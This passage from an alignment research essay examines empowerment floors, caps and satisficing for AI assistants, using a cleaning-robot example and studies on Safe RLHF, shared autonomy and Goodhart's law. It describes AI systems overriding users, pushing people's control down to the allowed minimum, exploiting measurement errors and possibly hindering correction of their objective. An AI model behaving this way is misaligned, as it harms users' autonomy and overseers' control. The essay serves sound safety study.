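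The simplest alternative is a fixed penalty that applies only below the floor. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train a language model this way, with harm as the cost:

maximise expected reward − λ · max(expected cost − limit, 0)

They prove that the best policy under this rule earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most R_max/λ, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 10, a λ of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. If rewards range from −10 to 10, two policies' rewards can differ by 20, so the excess can be twice as large. In practice, Pandit and colleagues used a moderate fixed λ and didn't calculate R_max.

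The penalty in their formula depends on the expected cost, and for a floor it matters a great deal whether the max is taken before or after averaging. Suppose the cleaning robot loses 4 units of reward per missing bit. If the penalty applies to the average, the coin toss has no shortfall and still earns 7.5, so it beats B. If the penalty applies separately to each day, A is worth only 6 and the coin toss 5.5, so B wins with 7. A day-by-day penalty protects the person better, but a large enough reward for A would still outweigh it.

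### Limits on how much an assistant may override its user

Nobody appears to have trained an agent under an explicit floor on human empowerment. A literature search in December 2026 found only systems that reward or maximise human empowerment. Du and colleagues used it as a bonus, while *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* makes it the whole objective. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds the empowerment of people nearby to the reward of a robot navigating to a target. The closest experiments that impose a limit come from shared autonomy, in which a person and an AI control the same machine.

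*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) limits how often an AI copilot can override its user. In the hard version of this limit, the copilot has a budget of overrides for each episode and is given the number remaining. When the budget runs out, the system carries out whatever the user chooses, so the limit holds in every episode regardless of how well training went.

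The soft version limits the average rate of overrides. The copilot receives a penalty λ for each override. This penalty rises after an override and falls slightly after each step without one, the same kind of rule as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*.

They tested both versions with simulated players in Lunar Lander and Super Mario Bros. The copilots stayed within the hard budget, but it worked badly for one simulated pilot that kept repeating its previous action, because its flights took longer and used up the budget. The soft version improved scores, but its copilots overrode the user often at every setting, and Tan and colleagues concede that it can't serve someone who wants very few interventions. They still describe a setting of 0.1 as a way for users to say that they don't want to lose control more than 10% of the time, but their results don't support that description.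 In Mario, a fixed penalty chosen by hand did best and came close to the highest possible score with overrides on 21% of steps.

An override budget doesn't measure what the person can still do, though it is easy to count and explain. A copilot could correct a hundred small thrusts without putting any landing site out of reach, while a single override at the wrong moment could end the flight.

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, reversed the roles of control and task by putting the floor on safety and trying to preserve the user's control. Their copilot adds a correction to the user's command, and training makes the corrections as small as possible while keeping a score for safe flying above a minimum. They minimised the corrections because a copilot that only had to avoid collisions could do so by cancelling every command and keeping the vehicle still.

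That didn't fully prevent the problem. One simulated pilot, which imitated novice players, crashed in 99.6% of Lunar Lander flights when it flew alone. With the copilot it crashed in 1.5%, but its rate of successful landings stayed at 0.3%. Real people did much better with the same copilot. The 16 participants landed successfully 90% of the time on average, and they rated the copilot as more helpful and trustworthy than a placebo that did nothing. In a harder task with a simulated drone, 11 of 16 participants crashed significantly less often, but only 7 reached the target significantly more often. The copilot was commonly observed overriding participants' commands and holding the drone steady until time ran out. So an assistant can meet a minimum on safety without bringing the person any closer to their goal.

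### What language models show about average limits

Research on language models provides more evidence of how well limits work in training. Most of it builds on Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues. Safe RLHF trains one model to score responses for helpfulness and another to score them for harm. It then trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit, using a multiplier that adjusts the weight given to harm during training.

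Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test on prompts that the model didn't train on. The model passes only if the average harm score is below the limit with a margin for error:

average + t × (standard deviation / √number of prompts) ≤ limit

The factor t is about 1.3 for 90% confidence. Suppose the limit is 0 and a model averages −0.3 with a standard deviation of 5. With 100 test prompts, the left side is about 0.35, so the model fails. With 4,000 prompts, it is about −0.2, and the model passes. If a model fails, the method returns no model, and the developer can fall back on the original.

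In one comparison of models trained under five increasingly strict limits, Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, while the new method met all five, though with only one run per limit. In a separate experiment at a single limit, the new method had no failures in 30 runs. An empowerment floor could use the same test, with simulated people in place of prompts. But the 90% figure is the level of confidence in the average, not the share of responses that are harmless, and it assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test.

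An average harm score can hide rare but severe harm. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the whole range of harm scores with those of the original model, and can give the worst scores extra weight. Judged by the harm model, 55% of the original model's responses were safe. Safe RLHF raised this to 93%, and a version of the new method that counts only the worst scores raised it to 97%. That version's average harm score was slightly worse than Safe RLHF's because it concentrates on the worst cases. Its advantage over Safe RLHF was also smaller when an independent judge compared their responses to a new set of harmful prompts. Its response was less harmful in 29% of comparisons, more harmful in 25%, and tied in the rest.

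Developers can also apply a limit without retraining the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for the right λ on a small set of prompts. Raising λ never raises the expected harm, so the method can search quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. λ then stays fixed, which avoids the oscillation. For each request, the system generates several responses and picks the one for which helpfulness minus λ times harm is highest.

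The theory behind the method assumes a form of soft maximisation, which keeps the system close to the original model. If the cleaning robot chose this way, with no initial preference among its plans and probabilities proportional to e^(R + λE), the search would settle on a λ of 2.5. The robot would choose A on 38% of days, B on 23% and C on 38%. The person would have exactly 2 bits on average, but fewer than 2 on more than a third of days.

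## Will the AI push people down to exactly the permitted minimum?

Under a floor of 2 bits, the cleaning robot chose plan B, which leaves the person exactly 2 bits. Floors often have this result. As long as the robot earns more by blocking more doors, blocking a little more improves any plan that leaves the person more control than the floor requires. Engineers call a constraint binding when the best plan meets it exactly.

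A robot with only a few plans to choose from may leave the person above the minimum. If τ were 1.5 bits and had to hold every day, the robot would still choose B, and the person would keep an extra half a bit only because no plan leaves exactly 1.5 bits.

### When a floor binds

Optimisation theory has a formula for this, called complementary slackness:

λ* · (E(π*) − τ) = 0

π* is the best way of behaving under the floor, and E(π*) is the control it leaves the person. λ* is the multiplier that matches the floor, or roughly the reward the robot would gain per bit if the designer lowered τ. The product is zero, so at least one of the two factors must be zero. As the tutorial *KKT Conditions, First-Order and Second-Order Optimization, and Distributed Optimization* (2021) explains, a constraint with a nonzero multiplier has nothing to spare, and a constraint with something to spare has a multiplier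 of zero. So if lowering the floor would earn the robot more, the person gets τ and no more. If the person gets more than τ, removing the floor wouldn't let the robot earn any more. Both factors can also be zero, if the robot's favourite plan happens to leave exactly τ.

When limits and penalties match, the highest reward possible while meeting the floor equals the maximum of R + λ*(E − τ). The policy π* achieves both, so λ*(E − τ) must be zero at π*.

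The usual proof assumes a floor on average control, a robot that may randomise, and at least one behaviour that leaves the person with strictly more control than τ (Slater's condition). *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) considers an agent that is unsure how its surroundings work, and requires such a behaviour for every possibility.

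*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses the same condition to put an upper limit on λ*. For any behaviour that leaves more control than the floor requires, λ* is at most the reward that behaviour gives up relative to the best permitted behaviour, divided by the extra control. With an average floor of 2 bits, the cleaning robot earns 7.5. Plan C earns 5 and has one bit to spare, so λ* is at most 2.5, which is its exact value here.

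The floor doesn't bind when the task doesn't conflict with the person's control. A robot that clears boxes out of a corridor earns reward for the same work that opens the doors, so its best plan leaves the person well above τ. Even when the two conflict, the robot can run out of reasons to reduce the person's control before it reaches the floor. If blocking three doors makes enough space for all the furniture, it gains nothing by blocking a fourth. But the floor doesn't give it a reason to leave the fourth door open. If two plans earn the same reward, and one leaves the person with 3 bits of empowerment and the other with 2, a floor of 2 bits allows both.

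The evidence from trained agents concerns limits on other kinds of cost. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) trained agents on six tasks in the video game Doom, with a limit on the average cost of unsafe behaviour such as standing on lava. An agent could always avoid these costs. On the three difficulty levels of the lava task, agents with the thermostat-like multiplier had average costs of 50.5, 50.4 and 49.0, while agents without a limit had costs of 173, 186 and 348. The constrained agents' costs hardly changed as the game became more dangerous, which suggests that the limit determined them. There were exceptions, such as a task about carrying weapons in which the same method's costs were about 50 on the two easier levels but only 34 on the hardest.

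Researchers sometimes treat unused room under a safety limit as a missed opportunity. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) notes that its cautious agent stays under the limit, and that an agent that went right up to it might earn more reward. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that any limit above zero in effect permits some violations, and recommends a limit of zero for events that should never happen. Applied to a person's control, a limit of zero would permit no loss at all, which would prevent the AI from doing a lot of housework.

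### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens without a required minimum. In the model, the world has several attributes, and a person wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level, b. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on it.

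They prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. The proof resembles the argument about the cleaning robot. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which this leads to disaster. Loosely, suppose that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, if even one missing attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low. Choosing more carefully which attributes to mention doesn't prevent this if any are still missing.

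Their example is a content recommendation service whose attributes are ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, so utility is 16. A robot that maximises revenue plus engagement is helpful at first, and if it raises the two together, utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the robot keeps increasing revenue and engagement past that point. If the lowest possible level is zero, diversity and well-being drop to zero, and utility falls to 14.1.

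A floor replaces b with a higher minimum:

| Floor | Revenue and engagement at the end | Utility at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 each | 14.1 |
| 3 on diversity only | 6.7 each | 16.5 |
| 3 on diversity and well-being | 6.4 each | 18.8 |
| 5 on both | 5 each | 20 |
| 6 on both | 3.7 each | 19.5 |
| 7 on both, their starting level | 1 each | 16 |

In every row, the protected attributes end up exactly at their floor. A floor of 3 on both still leaves the person better off than at the start, but with a floor on diversity alone, well-being falls to zero. Similarly, a robot can satisfy an empowerment floor by keeping every door in a house open and still run a vacuum cleaner all night, because the measure doesn't include sleep.

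The last row corresponds to the strictest protection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, in which the robot must hold every missing attribute constant. With a suitable objective, any gain by the robot's measure is then a real gain for the person. But in this example there is nothing to gain, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

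The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* assumes that more of any attribute always uses up resources, and this competition for resources is what makes the AI push an attribute down to its permitted minimum. The paper's 2020 NeurIPS meta-review includes a concern about how well the results apply to real-world settings.

### What people approve of

The objective of an assistant that learns from users' ratings includes their approval but not their control. If users disliked handing over their judgement, their ratings might still protect it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

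To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on their potential for three kinds of harm. In a check, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

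| Potential harm | What counts as severe | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?"

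Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that people had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but it was still above average when people had apparently adopted false beliefs.

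This suggests that training an AI on immediate approval could reward it for taking over people's judgement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more restrained answer, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. A more direct test used a preference model, which predicts the answers people prefer and serves as a source of reward in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to choose the best from samples of different sizes. Choosing from more answers made the result neither much more nor much less disempowering, so the preference model did little to encourage disempowering answers or to prevent them.

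Sharma and colleagues measured distorted beliefs, values and actions rather than channel capacity, and they say explicitly that their definition concerns outcomes. Someone who sends a breakup message that the AI wrote, and regrets it, could still have written their own. Their empowerment, measured as channel capacity, hasn't fallen, so an empowerment floor wouldn't have stopped the AI. But by Sharma and colleagues' definition, a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of their situation if they understand it and act on their own values. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow one person's growing reliance on AI over time.

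### A floor that follows people down

A floor tied to the person's present level of control can drop along with it, as happened when the robot measured that level again each morning. Limiting the loss per month only slows the decline. Suppose an AI may take up to 5% of a person's current control each month. If it takes the full 5% every month, someone who starts with 3 bits has 3 × 0.95¹², or about 1.6 bits, after a year, even though the AI never broke the rule.

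In the eight-room house, the robot couldn't use this allowance by closing rooms, because closing even one would reduce the person's bits by 6%. But it could let the doors become unreliable. The table shows how this would affect human power with ζ = 2, if the person can reach every room at first and each door works equally often.

| Time | Human power left | Chance that each door opens |
|---|---|---|
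| Start | 3 bits | 100% |
| 1 month | 2.85 bits | 95% |
| 6 months | 2.2 bits | 76% |
| 12 months | 1.6 bits | 62% |
| 24 months | 0.9 bits | 48% |

A fixed reference level prevents this. If the person must always keep 95% of their original 3 bits, the doors still open 95% of the time after two years.

Side-effect penalties have a similar problem when their baseline restarts at every step, as AUP's does. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues warn that if a task requires an action that causes damage later, such a baseline gives the agent no incentive to undo the damage. They recommend running the baseline from the beginning instead. A monthly floor has the same problem. If a shelf that the robot overloaded in March collapses across a doorway in April, the blocked doorway is part of the person's current level in May, so the floor gives the robot no incentive to clear it.

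Lindner and colleagues explain that when a penalty uses a baseline that runs from the beginning, an agent may collect its reward and then undo what it achieved to get back to the baseline. A floor doesn't reward an AI for undoing an improvement, but it allows the AI to do so as long as the person stays at or above τ.

### Ways to leave people more than the minimum

Designers could add a safety margin, such as setting τ at 2.5 bits for a person who needs 2. But the new floor would bind just as the old one did, so the person would end up with 2.5 bits if the robot could manage it. A margin protects against mistakes, including errors in measuring control, but the robot can still take away any control above the floor.

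λ* gives the price of a margin. If the floor applies to the average, half a bit at 2.5 units per bit lowers the cleaning robot's reward from 7.5 to 6.25. If the floor must hold every day, the robot has to switch from B to C, which costs 2 units. Tomilin and colleagues also found that stricter limits lowered rewards, sometimes out of proportion to the change in the limit. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) recommends pessimistic thresholds when strict compliance matters most. Its guarantee assumes that some behaviour can still beat the stricter threshold, and a margin that is too wide leaves no such behaviour.

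A small reward for control above the floor interferes less with the robot's task, but it also has less effect. Suppose the cleaning robot earns an extra w units for each bit of control above the floor of 2, and the floor still forbids plan A. The robot chooses B if w is below 2 and C if w is above 2. A small bonus therefore has no effect when leaving the person more control would set the robot's task back a lot. It helps when extra control barely affects the task, for example when the robot could put a chair either in a doorway or beside it. If the bonus is large, the problems of maximising control come back, as with the copilot that hovered instead of letting people land.

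A floor that rises with the person's abilities, like Heitzig and Potham's rule that long-term power must never decrease, would protect what they gain. If someone learns to use a stairlift and can reach two more rooms, the robot is not allowed to block those rooms later. But a gain from a lucky week or a measurement error also raises the floor permanently. A rising floor can also discourage the AI from helping. The cleaning robot earns 7 units a day under a floor of 2 bits but only 5 under a floor of 3. If teaching the person to open more doors would raise the floor from 2 to 3, a robot that plans a year ahead would lose 730 units by teaching them.

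Designers could also limit how hard the AI optimises. Under a floor of 2 bits, soft maximisation would make the robot choose between B and C at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(βR). With β = 1, it would choose B 88% of the time and leave the person 2.12 bits on average. With β = 0.1, it would choose B 55% of the time and leave 2.45 bits on average, but its average reward would fall to 6.1. The person would get the extra control at random, whether or not they needed it. A related option is an agent that stops once its task is going well enough.

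Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell limit the speed of optimisation instead. The person checks on the robot regularly and tells it to work on whichever attributes add the most utility per unit of resources. They prove that if the robot changes the world slowly enough between checks, and doesn't waste resources, the person's utility keeps rising until all the attributes add about the same amount per unit. The owner of the recommendation service would first have the robot work on revenue and engagement, then switch it off when all four attributes reached 5, for a utility of 20 instead of 14.1.

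This requires slow progress and an owner who can see what has changed and knows what matters. It also requires that the robot not waste resources. Without that assumption, the best protection against the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder the person's ability to change its objective, so a designer who relied on regular checks would need to protect that ability in particular.

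## Can an assistant value options only until there are enough?

A floor gives a robot no reason to leave a person with more control than τ. Rewarding the robot for every extra bit gives it a reason never to stop, as with the hovering copilot. A saturating value is a compromise that rewards the robot for the person's control only up to a set level.

In the simplest version, the robot maximises R + w·min(E, τ), where min(E, τ) is the smaller of the person's control, E, and the threshold, τ. With τ at 2 bits, the cleaning robot chooses plan B once w exceeds 3, and it never chooses C.

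Since min(E, τ) equals τ minus the shortfall, this formula ranks plans exactly as a fixed penalty of w per missing bit would. A large enough reward can therefore still outweigh the person's control, but the robot has a reason to help someone who is already below τ. Suppose a delivery has left the person with 1 bit, and the robot would have to give up 2 units of cleaning to clear it away. At w = 4 the second bit is worth 4 units, so the robot clears the delivery. A rule that only forbids the robot to push people below τ would give it no reason to clear the delivery.

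The value can also flatten out gradually, as with w·(1 − 2^(−E)), where each bit is worth half as much as the one before. Heitzig and Potham use a curve of this shape when they combine the power of several people. The table shows how much the second and third bits are worth under different curves, and when the robot chooses B.

| Value of control | Second bit | Third bit | B wins if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
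| w·E (weighted sum) | w | w | never |
| w·(1 − 2^(−E)) | w/4 | w/8 | between 12 and 16 |
| w·(1 − 4^(−E)) | 3w/16 | 3w/64 | between 16 and about 43 |
| w·min(E, 2) | w | 0 | above 3 |

Going from A to B loses 3 units of reward and going from B to C loses 2, so the robot chooses B at some weight w whenever the second bit is worth more than one and a half times as much as the third. A gradual curve doesn't need an exact threshold, but more options always add some value, so the robot goes back to choosing C when w is large enough.

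### The best menu for someone who makes mistakes

The usual reason for stopping at "enough" is that adding more options means giving up something else, such as 2 units of cleaning. Options can also interfere with each other, even when adding them means giving up nothing, which is why the best menu in Heitzig and Potham's example had only about six items.

The person wants one of k items. They choose at random, but the item they want has a weight of e^β and every other item has a weight of 1. The parameter β measures how reliably they choose. At β = 0 they pick blindly, and at a very high β they almost never make a mistake. Their chance of getting the item they want is

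C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Any of the k items could be the one they want, so the sum in the formula for human power has k equal terms:

I = log2(k · C^ζ) = log2 k + ζ·log2(e^β) − ζ·log2(e^β + k − 1)

A longer menu raises the first term and makes the last one more negative. The two effects balance when 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), which gives

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is 7.39 − 1, or about 6.4, and the best whole number is six.

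| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the wanted item | Empowerment | Human power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.6 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 12 | 40% | 3.6 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 4.3 bits | 0.65 bits |
| 41 | 16% | 5.4 bits | 0 bits |

By this measure, a menu of 41 items is no better for the person than no choice. A robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding items.

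The number six depends heavily on the two parameters. A more careful person, with β = 3, is best off with 19 items, and a careless one, with β = 1, with two. For the person with β = 2, the best menu has about 13 items if the designer sets ζ to 1.5 and three if ζ is 3. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 because of a symmetry that has no bearing on how many options people can handle. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log2 k bits. If chance picks the outcome instead, and each is equally likely whatever the person does, they have (1 − ζ)·log2 k bits, which is −log2 k when ζ is 2.

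The result is also a weaker argument for a cap than it first appears. Human power falls after the sixth item, so a robot that maximises it stops there without any threshold. A cap that gave the robot full credit at 2 bits of empowerment would instead leave it indifferent between a menu of four items and one of 400. The six-item limit also applies only within each menu. Heitzig and Potham's measure adds up across independent choices, so ten separate menus of six give this person 10.9 bits, and a robot that maximises human power would keep adding menus. To give the robot a reason to stop, the model would need to include people getting tired of choosing.

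Robots can also increase human power without adding options. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person who presses the wrong button 10% of the time tells a robot to do either A or B. If the robot obeys at once, the person's chance of getting what they want, slightly discounted for delay, is 0.89. If the robot asks for confirmation once, this rises to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no incentive to ask for confirmation.

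### Do people suffer from too many options?

Choice overload is the idea in psychology that extra options can harm people. The best-known evidence comes from a 2000 paper by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either six or 24 exotic jams. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but 30% of those who saw six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. In a second experiment, people rated their choice of chocolate 5.5 out of 7 on average when they chose from 30, and 6.3 when they chose from six.

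Later experiments often failed to find the effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The smaller sets averaged seven options and the larger ones 34. The mean effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means that people did worse with more options. One of the experiments repeated the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket, and its effect was also 0.02.

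An average near zero could mean that the number of options rarely matters, or that more options help some people and harm others. The results varied more than chance would explain, which suggests that the effect does differ, although a few studies with large effects in both directions accounted for most of the variation. The clearest difference was between people who knew what they liked and people who didn't. In three experiments by Alexander Chernev, people with a clear idea of their ideal product did better with the larger set, by about 0.3 standard deviations, while the others did worse by 0.5 to 0.7.

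A later meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015), did find a significant overall effect after accounting for four conditions in each experiment: how hard the decision was, how complex the options were, how unsure people were of their preferences, and whether they meant to buy or only to browse.

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that the two meta-analyses are compatible. If satisfaction rises and then falls as options are added, an experiment that compares only two set sizes can find benefit, harm or no effect, depending on where the peak is. They show mathematically and in simulations that the literature's pattern of conflicting results is likely only if satisfaction has such a peak and its position varies between people or situations. For example,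 familiarity with the options moves the peak toward larger sets, and time pressure can move it toward smaller ones.

The menu formula behaves the same way. Someone with β = 2 has 1.1 bits of human power with six jams but only 0.5 with 24. Someone with β = 3 has 1.9 bits with six jams and 2.4 with 24. An experiment that mixed these two kinds of people could easily find an average effect close to zero.

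There is decent evidence that too many options can harm people who don't know what they want, but little evidence for any particular number. Almost all of the evidence comes from shopping and similar choices, and none of the experiments involved losing access to a room. Most measured satisfaction or whether people chose anything, not whether they got what they wanted. The experiments also suggest that an assistant may help a person more by organising options than by removing them. In jelly bean studies that Scheibehenne and colleagues include, people took more from a larger assortment when it was well organised, with no significant difference when it was jumbled.

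### From satisficing to target ranges

Saturation limits how much control counts in the robot's objective, but the robot still maximizes task reward. It could instead stop once it has earned enough task reward.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s under the name satisficing. Real decision-makers have limited time and information, so they search until they find an option that meets their aspiration level, and then stop. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, turn this into a rule for an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown chances of success. It gives each action a score:

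score = number of tries × (success rate so far − aspiration level)

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. Suppose it has tried one action 20 times with a success rate of 40%, and another five times with a success rate of 60%. With an aspiration level of 30%, the scores are 2 and 1.5, so it stays with the familiar action even though the other has a higher observed success rate. With an aspiration level of 70%, the scores are −6 and −0.5, so it explores the action it has tried less. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if some action's true success rate is above the aspiration level, the agent eventually settles on such actions.

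Optimising is a special case of satisficing. If the aspiration level lies between the values of the best and second-best actions, only the best one is good enough. For example, if the cleaning robot needs a reward of at least 8, only plan A qualifies, which leaves the person with 1 bit of empowerment. If it needs at least 6, it can choose A or B, and a second rule that favours the person's control would select B. Without that rule, it may still choose A.

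SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, makes this criticism of satisficing in general. An agent that wants a result of at least some level can still maximise. The project therefore studies agents that aim for an exact value or for a range with an upper end, which they call an aspiration. For a single quantity, such as the number of apples to bring home, the method works like this:

1. For each situation, and for each action in it, calculate the lowest and highest total the agent could expect to reach.
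2. Give each action a target within its own range. Pick one action whose target is at or below the overall target, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the overall target.
4. See what happens, set a new target at the matching point in the new situation's range, and repeat.

Suppose the agent can buy at most one apple a day, has two days, and should bring home one. After buying nothing on the first day it could end up with zero or one, so that action gets a target of 0.5. Buying an apple gets a target of 1.5. The agent chooses between the two actions by coin toss, so that the average is 1. On the second day its remaining target is half an apple either way, so it tosses again. It comes home with one apple half the time, none a quarter of the time and two a quarter of the time.

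*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The target becomes a region, such as ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. The results the agent can achieve also form a region, whose shape can be complicated, so the method approximates it with a simpler shape that fits inside it. For two quantities, this is a triangle whose corners are the results of three reference policies. At each step, the agent shifts and shrinks the target region to fit what it could still achieve after each action, then mixes actions so that the average stays inside the original target.

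Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any achievable target in expectation if it has a correct model of a finite world in which it can never return to an earlier situation. The calculation also remains manageable in large worlds, because most of the computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. They couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, so that part of the claim rests on numerical experiments.

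For the cleaning robot, a target region might be a reward between 6 and 8 and between 2 and 2.5 bits of control. Plan B lies inside this region, but so does the average of a coin toss between A and C, which leaves the person with 1 bit half of the time. SatisfIA gives a more extreme example, in which an agent asked to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could randomise between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's algorithm is meant to avoid such extremes by mixing more moderate actions, but it guarantees only the average.

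Empowerment also fits this framework badly, because Dima and colleagues' method needs quantities that add up from step to step, as in a CMDP, and empowerment does not. A designer could use a simpler count, such as the number of open doors at the end of the day, but the target would then measure open doors rather than control.

### What "enough" leaves undecided

A robot with a saturating value can go too far in making sure that the person has enough, because it can always make this a little more certain. Suppose the value stops rising at 2 bits, and the person has 2 bits, with a 1% chance each day that a door jams and leaves them with 1. At w = 4, preventing this is worth 0.04 units a day to the robot, so it won't spend much time on the doors while there is cleaning to do. Once the house is clean, however, removing even a one-in-a-million chance of a jam is worth more than doing nothing.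 The robot might then test the doors all night, put a camera in every room, or try to keep out visitors who could move a chair into a doorway.

Dima and colleagues' framework lets a designer avoid this incentive by setting a target for a probability. If the target is at least a 95% chance that the person has 2 bits, then 95% and 99% are equally acceptable, and the robot has no reason to install cameras. It also has no reason to make easier improvements, such as fixing a loose hinge in ten seconds.

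Any hard cap makes the assistant indifferent to options above τ, so another rule determines what happens to them. If that rule is to maximise task reward, the person often ends up at exactly τ, as under a floor. If the reward is the same either way, the outcome may depend on an arbitrary detail of the code. A gradual curve breaks such ties in the person's favour, because the third bit still adds a little value.

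SatisfIA sees the freedom to choose among acceptable plans as an advantage, since designers can use it to make the agent safer. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for choosing, such as staying close to how people usually do the task or avoiding situations from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder. But sensible-sounding criteria can have odd effects. In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day, and the project wanted it to avoid extreme actions. A rule that kept its targets near the middle of what was still possible made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A similar rule that favoured moderate daily harvests made it do nothing for four days and then harvest the maximum on the last two.

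The project attributes the problem to these rules looking only one step ahead, and proposes others that look further. It also advises against following any such rule strictly, because designers will probably have forgotten some aspect of safety. Its agents would instead choose partly at random, with safer actions more likely. But a robot that chose this way in someone's house would sometimes block a door for no reason.

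A cap also depends on the designers having counted the right options. Suppose the robot leaves four of the eight rooms open, chosen without regard to what the person needs. If the person turns out to need one particular room, the chance that it is open is 50%. If they need two, the chance that both are open is 21%, and if they need three, it is 7%. Four rooms may be enough for someone who can choose which four, or whose needs the robot knows, but not for someone whose needs only become clear later. Scheibehenne and colleagues mention that large assortments have the advantage of protecting people who misjudge what they will want.

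This matters less if the robot can undo what it did. If the robot can move a stack of chairs in a minute and does so when asked, the person loses little by having only four open rooms. If it throws away the tools in the workshop because the person already has enough other options, they may not discover the loss until they need a saw. A designer could apply the cap only to options that the robot can quickly restore, and protect the rest even when the person seems to have plenty. The robot would then have to predict which losses are permanent, but it wouldn't have to guess which room the person will need.

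## Does a constraint resist Goodhart's law better than a maximised objective?

So far, the cleaning robot has known exactly how much control each plan would leave the person. A real robot would have to estimate this, and some estimates would be wrong. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated in 1975 about monetary policy, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Students who know more usually get higher marks, but students under enough pressure may cheat, and then their marks become a worse guide to what they know.

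The argument for constraints is that they depend less on the measure being accurate. A robot that maximises measured control seeks the highest reading, and extreme readings are often the least reliable. A floor of 2 bits only requires the measure to be accurate near 2 bits, so an error that turns 5 bits into 9 makes no difference.

A constraint may not resist Goodhart's law any better, because the robot is still optimising its task reward. If the empowerment measure wrongly passes some plans that leave the person too little control, those plans often earn the most reward, because the robot gives up none of it to preserve that control. A robot that searches for the best permitted plan will tend to find them, even though nobody designed it to exploit errors in the measure.

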